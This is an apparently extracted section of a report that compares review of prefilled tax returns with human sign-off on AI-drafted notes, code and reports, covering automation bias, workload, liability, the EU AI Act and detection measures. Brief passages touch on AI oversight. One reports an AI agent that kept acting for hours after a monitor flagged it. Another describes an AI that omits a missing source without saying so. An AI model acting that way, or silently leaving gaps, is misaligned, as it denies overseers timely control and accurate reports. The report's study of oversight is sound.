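*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Ziadeh and Knoche argue that differences in participants and tasks explain much of the conflict. In five of the studies that found bias, the participants were online workers with no stake in the task, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. In two more, experts in the field did a task that wasn't part of their job. In another three, experts did a realistic task, and the evidence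 of bias was much weaker. (These add up to ten, not nine, so the counts are approximate.) In all four studies that didn't find bias, experts did realistic tasks.

Online workers earn more if they finish quickly, so for them *c* is high, and *L* is close to zero. They may be a poor guide to how a doctor would behave with a real patient. But the experts in these studies also tended to have more realistic tasks, so the survey can't show whether expertise or realism mattered. Surgeons asked to predict reoffending might be as careless as online workers, who might themselves check their own tax returns carefully.

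The survey also conflicts with some of the newer medical experiments. Primary-care doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies to patients, although answering such messages is part of their job. One possible reason is that the patients were fictional. Another is that the doctors started from a finished reply, whereas the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on an AI when they see its recommendation before forming their own view.

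Studies also measure different things. The experiment with the doctors counted every missed error, whereas the pathology experiment counted only cases where an expert abandoned a correct answer. The same group of experts could therefore miss most errors by the first measure and show a bias of only 7% by the second.

The kind of knowledge an expert has may matter more than her general experience. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people with a chatbot had answered difficult questions better than the chatbot alone or people without it. On questions of fact, participants did worse if they had more than one exchange with the chatbot. Recchia and colleagues suggest that the successful participants answered from their own knowledge when they had it and otherwise accepted what the chatbot told them. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't,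 and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

In a review of 106 experiments, people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. But where people were better than the AI at the task, the combination beat both. A doctor who was in the room knows what her patient told her, and if the recording missed it, no improvement to the model will recover it. A specialist who checks an AI's summary of published research may have no such advantage.

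Expertise also makes a check both more effective and more expensive. Suppose an expert would find the error in the earlier example 95% of the time instead of 80%, but her time is worth 1,000 kroner an hour. A careful check by her is worth 95 kroner, which pays for less than six minutes of her time, compared with 24 minutes of the taxpayer's. Unless she can check more than four times as fast as the taxpayer, she has more reason to sign without reading closely.

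## How does a taxpayer differ from an expert reviewer?

Besides the value of their time, taxpayers and expert reviewers differ in what they know, how many drafts they receive and who suffers if they miss an error. Some of these differences make the tax record too optimistic a guide to how people will review AI drafts, while others make it too pessimistic.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person can oversee an AI system effectively only if she has the power to change the outcome, knows enough about the situation, controls her own attention and actions, and wants to prevent the harm. Taxpayers and experts tend to fall short on different conditions. The carpenter with the doubled wages knows what he earned and wants the error fixed, but if the field is locked, he can't change it himself. The doctor can easily delete the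 false allergy, but at the end of a long shift she may be unable to concentrate on the note.

The tax record probably somewhat understates how often expert reviewers would correct errors they notice. Some Danes who leave a wrong figure in place may have noticed it but been unwilling to phone their employer to get it corrected, whereas an expert can usually rewrite any part of an AI draft.

### Knowing the facts and knowing the rules

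Taxpayers know first-hand who employed them, roughly what they earned and how far they drive to work. A reviewer often has no such knowledge of what an AI draft describes. If an AI summarises 40 research articles, she has to read the articles to be sure the summary is right, which is most of the work the AI should have saved her. The results from prefilled tax returns are therefore too optimistic a guide to how well reviewers like her would do. In the tax experiments, people did best when they had just written down the true amounts themselves, and few reviewers have done the equivalent.

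Taxpayers tend to know the facts of their own case but not the rules, while experts tend to know the rules but not always the facts. A newcomer to Sweden knows how far she commutes, but she may not know that she can deduct the cost. A lawyer who reviews an AI-drafted lease will probably notice if it doesn't cover repairs, because leases normally do. But she can't tell if the rent is 500 kroner lower than the parties agreed on the phone. The tax record therefore probably underestimates how often expert reviewers would catch missing items that any specialist would expect to see, and overestimates how often they would catch wrong facts that only someone who was there could spot.

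Taxpayers lose their advantage when the authority's figure comes from a statistical model instead of an employer's report. Denmark has been introducing an automated system that values homes for property tax. Ullits, in *Artificial intelligence and property valuation*, describes it as a set of connected systems and machine-learning models that, at least in theory, reaches decisions without an official. The decision letters are about 22 pages long, yet many owners struggled to understand how the authority had arrived at its figure.

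One owner asked for the data behind his valuation for 2020. The agency's reply showed that it had stored only a fraction of the processing. It would have had to reconstruct the valuation, which it said might be impossible because the code and data structure had changed so much since then. Another owner asked for the source code, but the agency refused and the appeals body rejected his complaint.

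These owners still know things that may be missing from the model's data, such as a leaking roof. But they can't check how the model used the data it had. If an owner expected a valuation of 2.8 million kroner and gets 3.2 million, he can't easily tell whether the model is wrong or he misjudged the market. A manager who reads an AI's sales forecast is in much the same position.

Some errors can't be detected by someone who sees only one result. Ullits gives the example of a French university admissions system. Outsiders who got access to its source code discovered that it allocated places at random if a course had too many applicants, although the law required university heads to give reasons for each decision. An applicant could not have learned this from her own letter. Ullits suggests that Denmark introduce a similar right of access, mainly so that outsiders can test such systems, since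 the code wouldn't necessarily help an individual owner.

### Reported figures and generated text

The tax authority fills in most of a prefilled return by adding up reported figures under fixed rules. Each figure has a label and a source, so an employee who doubts her wage figure knows what it should represent and whom to ask about it. Generated text is harder to check. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) contrasts it with a thermometer reading, which any reader knows is a temperature. Someone who reads generated text must first work out whether a sentence is a factual report, an inference, an opinion or something else, because each needs a different kind of check. When a reviewer reads in an AI-drafted note that a patient tolerates his new tablets well, the patient may have said so, or the AI may have inferred it because he didn't complain.

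The tax authority also knows where many of its gaps are. For example, it flags a share sale if it has no figure for the gain. An AI's gaps may be in a different place in every draft, and it may not report them.

Suppose a manager asks an AI for a cost report based on five files. One is missing, and the AI writes a polished report from the other four without mentioning it. She cannot tell from the report that anything is missing unless she remembers what was in the fifth file. Taxpayers get more help finding such gaps, so the record of prefilled tax returns is too optimistic a guide to how well she would catch one.

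Another difference is how many people see the same error. If a large employer's payroll system makes a mistake, it may affect every employee's return. Suppose that each employee has only a 5% chance of noticing. If 100 employees check independently, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

After one phone call, the employer can correct all 100 reports. Something like this happened in 2004, when complaints from a minority of recipients exposed the errors in the Danish commuting deductions. By contrast, an AI scribe may invent an allergy in one patient's note, which only one doctor reads before it takes effect. If she also has a 5% chance of noticing the error, it will very likely survive. AI models repeat some kinds of mistake, but the doctors who notice them may work in different hospitals and never tell each other. So even if doctors were as careful as taxpayers,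 fewer of the errors in their drafts would be discovered.

Code is a partial exception because a programmer can run a program to see whether it works, whereas a taxpayer can check a wage figure only against another record. But many of the programmers who tested an agent's code missed its silent defects, so this advantage depends on choosing the right test.

### One return a year or a stream of drafts

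In 2026 Danes had about two months to check one tax notice. A doctor may have 20 notes to sign before she can go home. In software, the volume can be far greater. If an engineer supervised an AI that rewrote a 500,000-line program in ten days, she would have 50,000 lines to check each day. Reading them all in eight hours would mean reading about 100 lines a minute without a break. Nobody can check code properly at that speed, so the quality of the result would depend mostly on something other than line-by-line reading.

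Naito expresses the limit as a simple inequality. If *V* is the number of drafts, *L* the time a proper review of each one takes and *C* the reviewer's available time, proper review is possible only if

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*.

If the doctor's 20 notes need three minutes each and she has half an hour, she can check ten properly or give all 20 half the time they need. A taxpayer seldom faces this limit because he has only one return. Most of the Danes who looked at their notices for 70 seconds could presumably have found more time. Many reviewers of AI drafts couldn't, so the tax record gives too optimistic a picture of their checking.

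Experts can review less thoroughly when they have less time. Naito cites research on patent examiners, the officials who decide whether an invention deserves a patent, whose promotions reduced the hours they had for each application. After being promoted, they searched less and granted more patents, and the average validity of those patents was lower. Because the examiners were doing their ordinary jobs, this is better evidence about experts than an experiment with invented cases would be.

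Academic reviewers have similar trouble. About one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 by two computer-science conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, contained at least two references that an AI had probably made up. The reviewers could have looked these up. But the figure excludes rejected papers, so it doesn't measure what share of invented references the reviewers caught.

More accurate drafts won't solve the problem if their number grows fast enough. Suppose an office's AI writes 100 drafts and gets 4 wrong. If the error rate halves while output triples, 6 will be wrong. Hiring more reviewers only delays the overload. Naito calculates that if the reviewing load grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gains 2.6 years. The growth rate is only an illustration, and the argument fits patent offices, courts and journals better than hospitals, where the number of patients limits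 the number of notes. But the load can jump. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

The number of drafts also doesn't determine how much reviewing they need. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach a 76% reliability target, the first needed human review on 39.2% of tasks and the second on 29.6%, a difference of roughly 100 reviews per 1,000 tasks. Perhaps the second system's doubtful cases were easier to pick out.

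Frequent reviewers have an advantage over taxpayers. A doctor who reviews notes every day doesn't face the initial effort that may put people off editing a tax form once a year, and she may learn that her scribe often confuses left and right. In this respect, the tax record understates how well frequent reviewers can do, though practice is unlikely to make up for a severe shortage of time.

### Who bears the loss

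Taxpayers lose money if they miss an error that raises their tax, but when a doctor misses a false allergy in an AI-drafted note, the patient bears the harm. Taxpayers therefore have more reason to check, so the evidence from prefilled returns overstates how well expert reviewers will catch such errors. Some taxpayers also keep quiet about errors in their favour, which most reviewers have no motive to do, so the same evidence understates how often reviewers will correct the errors they notice.

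But professionals may have their own reasons to hurry. A lawyer on a fixed fee earns the same whether she spends ten minutes or two hours on a contract, and a programmer with a deadline may be glad to accept code that seems to work.

The stakes are also usually lower for taxpayers. Many tax errors cost a few hundred kroner, and a Dane can correct a notice for up to three years. Someone who only glances at such a notice may be able to check carefully, and might do so if a life depended on it. Professional duty and the fear of embarrassment in front of colleagues may also motivate experts more than a small refund motivates taxpayers. These are good reasons to expect experts to do better than taxpayers, but the primary-care doctors missed two thirds of the faulty replies, which is a reason not to expect too much.

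Experts may also need support to act on what they find. According to *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, oversight depends partly on whether the institution will accept the consequences when a reviewer overrides the system. A taxpayer can claim a deduction without anyone's permission, but a junior analyst who rejects an AI-written report the day before a board meeting may have to explain the delay to her manager. In this respect, the tax record is too optimistic a guide to expert review.

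### Who answers for a wrong figure?

In Denmark, whether a taxpayer could be penalized for a wrong figure has depended partly on whether she could change it. A Danish court judgment quotes a former version of the Tax Control Act, which ruled out penalties for the taxpayer if a locked figure was wrong and made her tax too low. The exemption covered only penalties, so she could presumably still owe the missing tax. It fits Sterz and colleagues' view that the power to affect the outcome is part of moral responsibility, since a taxpayer who can't edit a figure has little of that power.

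The body that should have reported the figure may also be held responsible. *Skattekontrolloven med kommentarer*, a 2019 commentary on the Danish Tax Control Act, explains that failing to file a required report can be punished as severely as filing a false one. If the body leaves the figure out so that someone pays too little tax, the punishment can be prison and a fine equal to the evaded tax. Danish law therefore gives those who supply information for the draft their own reason to report it correctly.

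Matre and Anderson explain in *Penalty tax on digital errors* that a taxpayer in Sweden may have to pay a surcharge if she gives incorrect information, or leaves something out, and her tax is too low as a result. There is no surcharge if the tax agency saw, or should have seen, that the information was wrong, because the agency then has a duty to investigate. The taxpayer's intentions matter little in deciding whether a surcharge applies, but they can matter later, when the agency or a court decides whether to waive all or part of it.

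Suppose an employer reports a salary of 300,000 kronor instead of 350,000, and the employee approves the draft. The agency has no obvious reason to doubt the employer's figure, so the exception probably doesn't protect her. She would have to argue for a waiver because the mistake began with her employer. If the employer had reported 400,000, she would pay too much tax but face no surcharge. Swedish taxpayers therefore have some financial reason to look for errors in either direction.

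Matre and Anderson also discuss a Norwegian case in which a company's employee picked the wrong option in a drop-down menu, and the software put an incorrect deduction of 155.6 million kroner into the return. The tax authority imposed a penalty of 6.85 million. Three of the five Supreme Court judges treated the mistake as an obvious writing error, which is exempt from the penalty, because the figure in the return wasn't the one the employee had meant to enter. The other two thought that choosing from a menu looked like a deliberate decision, and that she seemed to have judged the entries to be correct.

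The majority's test would probably give little protection to someone who reads an AI draft, believes it and signs. She meant to approve exactly what it contained, so her mistake is an error of judgement rather than a misclick.

Professionals usually answer for everything they sign. A doctor who signs a note with a false allergy may face a complaint or a negligence claim. She can't defend herself by saying that the AI wrote it or that the field was locked, because she could have changed every word. This broader liability might make experts more careful than taxpayers, in which case the tax record understates how carefully experts would review. But liability can have this effect only if the expert expects someone to find the error and trace it to her, and it doesn't give her more time to read.

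### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the companies that develop these systems (providers) to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 26 requires the organisations that use them (deployers) to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

Article 14 also names automation bias. Providers must enable the people who oversee the system to "remain aware" that they may rely on its output too much. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first provision of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They doubt that the duty falls on the right party, because the provider must make people aware of automation bias, which depends partly on how the deployer organises the work. For example, a software company that displays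 a warning about over-reliance can't stop a hospital from giving its doctors 30 seconds per note.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the duty to be hard to enforce. To prove that a reviewer relied too much on the AI, a regulator would need to know what she should have decided, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. A taxpayer's duty to check a return is easier to enforce, because auditors can usually work out the correct tax.

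These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into regulated products.

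The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to an updated timeline in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). There is therefore no record yet of whether Article 14 makes people review more carefully.

If Article 14 of the EU AI Act works as intended, reviewers of high-risk systems will have skills and support that no tax authority requires taxpayers to have, and the evidence from prefilled tax returns will be too pessimistic a guide to their work. But the European Commission has estimated that only 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, so most people who approve AI drafts will probably get no help from Article 14.

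### Can a duty to review do harm?

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that requiring people to oversee government algorithms can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), he argues that such policies assume people can do the job, although the evidence suggests that they often can't. A government can then defend a flawed system by pointing to the official who checks its output. If the system harms someone, that official gets the blame instead of the people who chose or built it.

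Naito mentions the researcher Elish's name for this position, the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and the human reviewer likewise absorbs the blame for a failure she had little power to prevent. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) reports that Green told the Financial Times in 2025 that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. For them, the duty to review can add responsibility without adding real control.

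Before an institution adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to show that the algorithm is suitable for the task and to produce evidence that the planned human oversight works.

Defenders of human oversight accept much of this diagnosis. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls oversight a "critical—and perhaps final—safeguard", but concedes that it fails easily and that poor design can create an illusion of control. The paper argues that institutions should therefore design oversight properly. It defines oversight as deliberate, so an organisation must choose particular people for the role, train them and give them enough time and authority. It also calls for several layers of oversight. For example, a radiologist might correct a single report while a developer checks thousands of reports for patterns of error that no individual radiologist would recognise.

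Sterz and colleagues add that the evidence is mixed, since human operators have caught automated systems' errors in some studies. *The Human Oversight Fallacy* argues that oversight is still a necessary safeguard, but that it should no longer consist mainly of people approving finished output.

The two sides therefore disagree less about whether an untested sign-off is a safeguard than about what to do until someone has tested it. Green's answer stops institutions from using a signature as an excuse. But many organisations will use AI anyway, and a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is better than none if everyone knows that she misses the rest. She becomes dangerous when people assume that she catches nearly all of them and drop other checks.

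The Danish tax authority doesn't need to claim that citizens' review keeps wage figures accurate, because it has independent reports and automatic checks. It would fail Green's test if it did, since nobody has measured how many wrong figures citizens catch. A hospital that relies on its doctors' signatures to make an AI scribe safe needs evidence of how many errors those doctors catch.

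## What makes a sign-off catch more errors?

An organisation can try to raise its reviewers' detection rate by changing what they do with each draft, how many errors reach them, or what happens after they sign. Hardly anyone has tested these measures on people who approve AI drafts as part of their job, so most of the evidence comes from online experiments and related fields.

### Deciding before reading

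A reviewer who writes down her own answer before opening the draft has something to compare it with, but the draft still influences her. The pathologists who judged each image two weeks before seeing the AI's estimate moved almost halfway towards it. A first answer also helps little if the reviewer doesn't know the subject, as with the people who guessed at hard questions before discussing them with a chatbot.

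A doctor who writes a whole note before reading the AI's saves no time. She could instead first write down only the most important facts, such as allergies and medication changes, and then compare them with the draft. The Cologne participants, who changed 93% of the wrong amounts in their tax returns, had recorded their earnings in much the same way. Nobody seems to have tested this idea on AI drafts.

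The experiments closest to this question make people stop and think before they approve something. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2021 study in which such interruptions made people rely less on an AI's suggestions. The most effective interruptions also tended to annoy people.

In one experiment, 214 people reviewed five AI-written drafts, three of which contained planted errors. Before their final verdict, some participants had to identify the assumptions behind the AI's plan for the text. Others had to say what would happen if a step in the plan changed, a third group did both, and a control group did neither. People who looked for assumptions accepted fewer wrong drafts than those who answered the what-if questions, but neither group clearly beat the control group in the simple comparisons.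 The paper's adjusted analysis seems to contradict these comparisons on accuracy, so the benefit remains uncertain. Participants found the what-if questions more helpful, which suggests that reviewers' opinions are a poor way to choose between such measures.

In the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, first reading the chatbot's arguments for both answers made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall. If an AI is right three quarters of the time, a loss of 3 percentage points in people's accuracy on its right answers cancels a gain of 9 points on its wrong ones.

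### Leaving the riskiest items blank

Leaving a field blank makes the reviewer notice that it needs an answer. Denmark did this when it stopped prefilling the commuting deduction. For AI-drafted work, the hard part is choosing which items to leave blank.

*ARISMA* (2026), a set of guidelines for using AI in reviews of published research, sorts items by how much harm an error would do. An AI may fill in a study's country or design for a person to verify quickly, but a person must check sample sizes, effect estimates and other critical numbers line by line against the source. The guidelines cite a test in which some models were only 24% to 56% accurate when extracting means and standard deviations from clinical trials. Leaving such fields blank for a person to fill in would go further, because *ARISMA* still lets the AI propose the numbers.

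The British tax experiment suggests roughly how accurate an AI must be for prefilling to work better than leaving fields blank. Suppose an expert treats the AI's figures as the participants treated prefilled amounts, keeping 99% of the correct ones and correcting half of the wrong ones. If she fills in 95% of blank fields correctly, prefilling does better only when the AI is right at least 92% of the time.

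People also make mistakes when they fill in blank fields, and a busy reviewer may copy the missing number from another paragraph of the draft. Software could catch some of these mistakes by hiding the AI's figure until the reviewer has entered her own, then flagging any disagreement. If she is wrong on 5% of items, the AI is wrong on 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both are wrong on 1%. *ARISMA* cites an evaluation that judged OpenAI's GPT-4o adequate as a second reader, but not as the only reader. The *ARISMA* guidelines are a proposal and don't include a trial of the whole procedure.

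### Making corrections as easy as approval

The annotation experiment with 2,784 participants supports making corrections easy, but it also shows a drawback. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), participants checked emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. To reject a figure, some participants only had to mark it as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct one.

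Participants who had to enter the right figure missed more errors, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), though the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues adjusted for participants' characteristics and the time they took. Making rejection easy therefore seems to lead people to reject more figures, both wrong and correct. That makes sense for a possible allergy, because a missed error could be fatal and a false alarm only means a phone call. It makes less sense for the wording of a letter. Someone also still has to find the right answer, so part of the work just moves to another person.

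Making corrections easier doesn't help people find errors they lack the knowledge to recognise. Participants caught 82% of typing errors in the figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, although the bonus was only 75 pence.

The alternative is to make approval harder, for example by requiring a confirmation for each item. On tax forms, this helped only when the draft overstated what people owed. A reviewer who confirms 20 items in every note may also learn to tick the boxes without reading.

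### Showing the source of each claim

A link from each claim to the evidence behind it makes checking faster. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, offers a model of why this might matter more than a better AI. Like the taxpayer deciding how long to check her return, the worker in his model stops once more checking would cost more than it saves. Let *κ* be the average number of minutes she needs to find an error if there is one, *R* the minutes she needs to repair it and *c* the minutes that somebody later loses if she misses it. As long as checking is worthwhile at all, the share of finished drafts with an error is

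*κ*/(*c* − *R*).

If she needs 5 minutes to find an error and 10 to repair it, and a missed error results in ten lost hours, this share is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. The AI's error rate isn't in the formula because she checks less when the AI improves. If source links halve the time she needs to find an error, the share falls to 0.42%.

Results from experiments with real people are less clear. In *PaperTrail* (2026), 26 NASA researchers edited AI-written texts about unfamiliar papers using two displays. One linked sentences to passages in the papers, and the other broke the AI's answers into claims with evidence for each. The second display also listed relevant claims that the answers had left out, which could help people catch omission errors.

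The researchers trusted the AI less with the detailed display (3.7 versus 4.2 on a seven-point scale), but they kept about as much of its text. They also found the display harder to use. More than half said they were short of time, and one reported making no edits. The experiment measured how many words they changed, so it can't show whether they caught more errors.

A simpler display did better in Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), *Beyond "Made with AI"*, a study of 81 people. Participants who saw how much verified evidence supported a text could distinguish true texts from fabricated ones, while those who saw no such signal could not. But this display was idealised, and real software first has to match evidence to claims. In a separate test on 200 samples, the amount of evidence the software retrieved wasn't enough on its own. A display that links a false claim to a real but irrelevant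 article might even reassure a reviewer who doesn't open the link.

### Planting known errors

X-ray machines at many airports occasionally add the image of a weapon to the picture of an ordinary bag. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that the screener then gets a message showing whether she spotted or missed it. She also gets a message if she raises an alarm when no image was planted. The planted images make threats less rare, give screeners regular feedback and let the airport measure how many threats screeners detect.

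Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* that AI developers do something similar with their AI agents' work. A company would plant flaws, such as a hidden weakness in code, and report how many got past both its automatic monitors and its human reviewers. The paper notes that US laboratories already have to analyse samples whose true results only the testers know. Outside researchers have tested AI companies' automatic monitors with planted flaws, but nobody has published such a test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

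Planted errors would probably have to be frequent to keep reviewers alert. In the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when the automatic checks had failed on the task just before. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed the defect in 1 of 11 cases. Those 11 cases came from only six people, but the result suggests that the extra attention fades quickly.

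Feedback may also help people catch more errors. Beck and colleagues made the first three AI suggestions either all right or all wrong, and this had no clear effect on how well participants checked the rest. But nobody told the participants that the early suggestions were wrong, whereas the programmers could see that the checks had failed.

Measuring an individual reviewer's detection rate takes a long time. If she catches 30 of 100 planted errors, her true rate is probably between 22% and 40%. If one draft in 50 contains a planted error, she has to review 5,000 drafts before the organisation has even that rough an estimate. A doctor who signs 20 notes a day would need about a year, although a department of 25 such doctors could measure its combined rate in about two weeks.

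The figure would also apply only to errors like the planted ones, and Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may check more carefully when they suspect a test. The software must remove every planted error before the document takes effect. The imaginary weapon at the airport disappears from the screen, but a planted allergy left in a patient's record could harm the patient.

### Adding a second reviewer

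If two people each catch 30% of the errors independently, together they catch 51%, because both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. By a similar calculation, two doctors in the experiment on AI-drafted replies to patients would have caught about 57% of the errors, compared with 33% for one doctor, if they had read each draft separately and somebody had kept every correction.

People working together may do much worse than this. In early flight-simulator experiments, crews resisted automation bias no better than pilots flying alone. Perhaps each crew member assumed the other was watching. A second reviewer who sees a colleague's signature on the draft has the same reason to relax, so the two should read separately. Researchers don't appear to have tested pairs of people on AI-drafted text.

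Two reviewers may also overlook the same things. Suppose each reviewer catches 60% of the easy errors, which are half of the total, and none can detect the rest without more information. One reviewer then catches 30% of all errors, two catch 42% and three catch 47%. A second reviewer who knows something different, such as a pharmacist reading a doctor's note, might find errors that a second doctor would miss. It may also help if one reviewer is sceptical of AI. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people with a less favourable view of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures. A second reviewer roughly doubles the cost of reviewing, so adding one suits documents where a missed error would be very expensive.

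### Automatic checks before the draft arrives

Software can remove some errors before anyone reads the draft. It can look up every legal citation, compare the drugs in a note with the patient's prescriptions, or run a program's tests. Suppose an AI produces 1,000 drafts, of which 50 are wrong, and a reviewer catches 30% of the wrong ones, missing 35. If an automatic check first corrects 30 of the wrong drafts, 20 reach her, and at the same detection rate she misses 14. But people miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. If her detection rate halves to 15%, she misses 17.

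| | Wrong drafts she receives | Detection rate | Wrong drafts she catches | Wrong drafts left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No automatic check | 50 | 30% | 15 | 35 |
| Check, same attention | 20 | 30% | 6 | 14 |
| Check, less attention | 20 | 15% | 3 | 17 |

In this example, the check would be worth having even if she stopped reading, because 20 wrong drafts would remain instead of 35. But if the check removed only 5 errors, and her detection rate halved because she believed the software had dealt with the problem, about 38 wrong drafts would remain, more than without the check. At that lower detection rate, the check would have to remove at least 9 errors to leave fewer than 35 wrong drafts.

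Some reviewers seem to rely on checks in this way. One programmer in the coding experiment reported assuming the solution was correct because it had passed.

An AI can also do the checking, but it may miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the draft. How thoroughly it checks may depend on its instructions. Lijo gave an AI reviewer business briefs with nine figures each to check. When he told it that errors were ten times rarer than they were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. When he told it the true rate, it let none through. This is not direct evidence about people, but it matters to any organisation that uses AI for the first check.

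### Random audits afterwards

A random audit can reveal whether the reviewer with the automatic check is still catching 30% of the errors or only 15%. The organisation picks finished drafts at random, and someone checks them thoroughly against the original sources. But counting the remaining errors isn't a practical way to measure the difference. Those catch rates leave 14 and 17 wrong drafts per 1,000, and telling them apart reliably would take an audit of roughly 13,000 drafts.

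It is much easier to combine the audit with a record of the reviewer's corrections, which software can keep at almost no cost. Over 10,000 drafts, she would correct 60 if she caught 30% of the errors, but only 30 if she caught 15%. The number of corrections isn't enough on its own, because it could also have fallen if fewer errors had reached her. The audit fills this gap by estimating how many she missed:

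- If an audit of 2,000 finished drafts finds 28 errors, about 140 remain in all 10,000. With 60 corrections, her detection rate is 60/(60 + 140) = 30%.
- If the audit finds 34 errors, about 170 remain. With 30 corrections, her detection rate is 30/(30 + 170) = 15%.

The numbers will vary by chance, but an audit of this size would usually distinguish the two cases. The auditor also has to check that the corrections were right. At ten minutes per draft, auditing 2,000 drafts would take about 333 hours.

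An audit fails if the auditor makes the same mistakes as the reviewer. The Danish auditors who started from what was on the tax form overlooked most of the missing charitable deductions. Someone auditing a medical note should therefore go through the recording of the consultation before opening the note. A wrong draft may also do harm before the audit is over, unless the organisation holds drafts back until then.

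### Limiting how much one person approves

Limiting how many drafts a reviewer can approve leaves more time for each one. The best evidence that this helps is indirect and comes from the patent examiners, whose work got worse when they had fewer hours per application. In the coding experiment, participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. But some of the extra time went into the repair, so forcing people to slow down might not make them catch more defects. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had ample time and still did no better than the model.

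A limit on what enters review should probably depend on the amount of work in each document, since one patent application may have three claims and ten pages while another has fifty claims and 120 pages. Naito proposes a score based on features that a computer can count, such as pages and references, so that nobody has to judge the content first. In his simulations, limiting how much work enters review keeps the load manageable for a median of three years longer than improving supervision alone. But the simulations rest on assumed values, and he hasn't tested the limit on real reviewers.

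If the AI keeps producing drafts at the same rate, a limit on approvals creates a queue. Pistillo and colleagues report that people at the AI company Anthropic review about 50 records of AI agents' activity a week. If one incident produced 5,000 warnings, reviewing them at that rate would take almost two years. Managers would then face pressure to raise the limit or let another AI do the reviewing.

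### When to drop the sign-off

Below some error rate, reading every draft takes more time than it saves. In Lijo's model, the threshold is again *κ*/(*c* − *R*), so if each missed error wastes ten hours, checking stops being worthwhile when fewer than 0.85% of drafts are wrong. If a missed error wastes only two hours, the threshold is about 4.5%. In the example, 2% of the drafts that have been through the automatic check are wrong, so they would then not be worth reading.

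An organisation first has to show that its drafts are good enough. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.85% are wrong, it would need to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. An AI that was wrong only 0.5% of the time would pass this test about one time in six, so in practice the organisation would need to audit more drafts and tolerate a few errors.

Time spent on sign-off could also be spent on audits. Suppose the reviewer in the example spends two minutes on each of the 1,000 drafts, or about 33 hours. In that time, auditors could spend ten minutes on each of 200 drafts. If they worked before the drafts took effect and found every error in their sample, they would catch about 4 of the 20 errors and leave 16. The attentive reviewer leaves 14 and the inattentive one leaves 17, so replacing the reviewer with audits would reduce errors only if she has stopped paying attention. Unlike her sign-off,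 the audits would also measure the error rate.

The comparison leaves out several things a sign-off can provide. A doctor may know that the patient mentioned a new tablet after the recording stopped, which neither software nor an auditor could learn from the recording. A person who reads every draft may also notice a sudden change sooner. If a software update made 10 of an office's 100 daily drafts wrong, reviewers who catch only 15% of errors would still find one or two on the first day. An audit of two drafts a day would take five days on average to find its first.

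Later checks are also a poor substitute when an action is hard to undo. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed, an automatic monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the agent kept running for another two and a half hours. People who stop reviewing may also lose the skill. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues said their coding skills were "getting rusty" because AI now generated everything.

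At some AI developers, less than 0.01% of agent activity reaches human safety reviewers, according to Pistillo and colleagues. They propose that companies list the decisions that only a person may authorise, such as starting a large training run or deploying a model, and plant flawed proposals among the requests for approval to see how many the person rejects. People wouldn't have to read the rest of the agents' activity.

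A hospital could divide a single medical note in the same way. The doctor would confirm the allergies and medication changes, which she knows about first-hand and where errors could do the most harm. Automatic checks and random audits would cover the rest, and her signature would no longer imply that she had read those parts.
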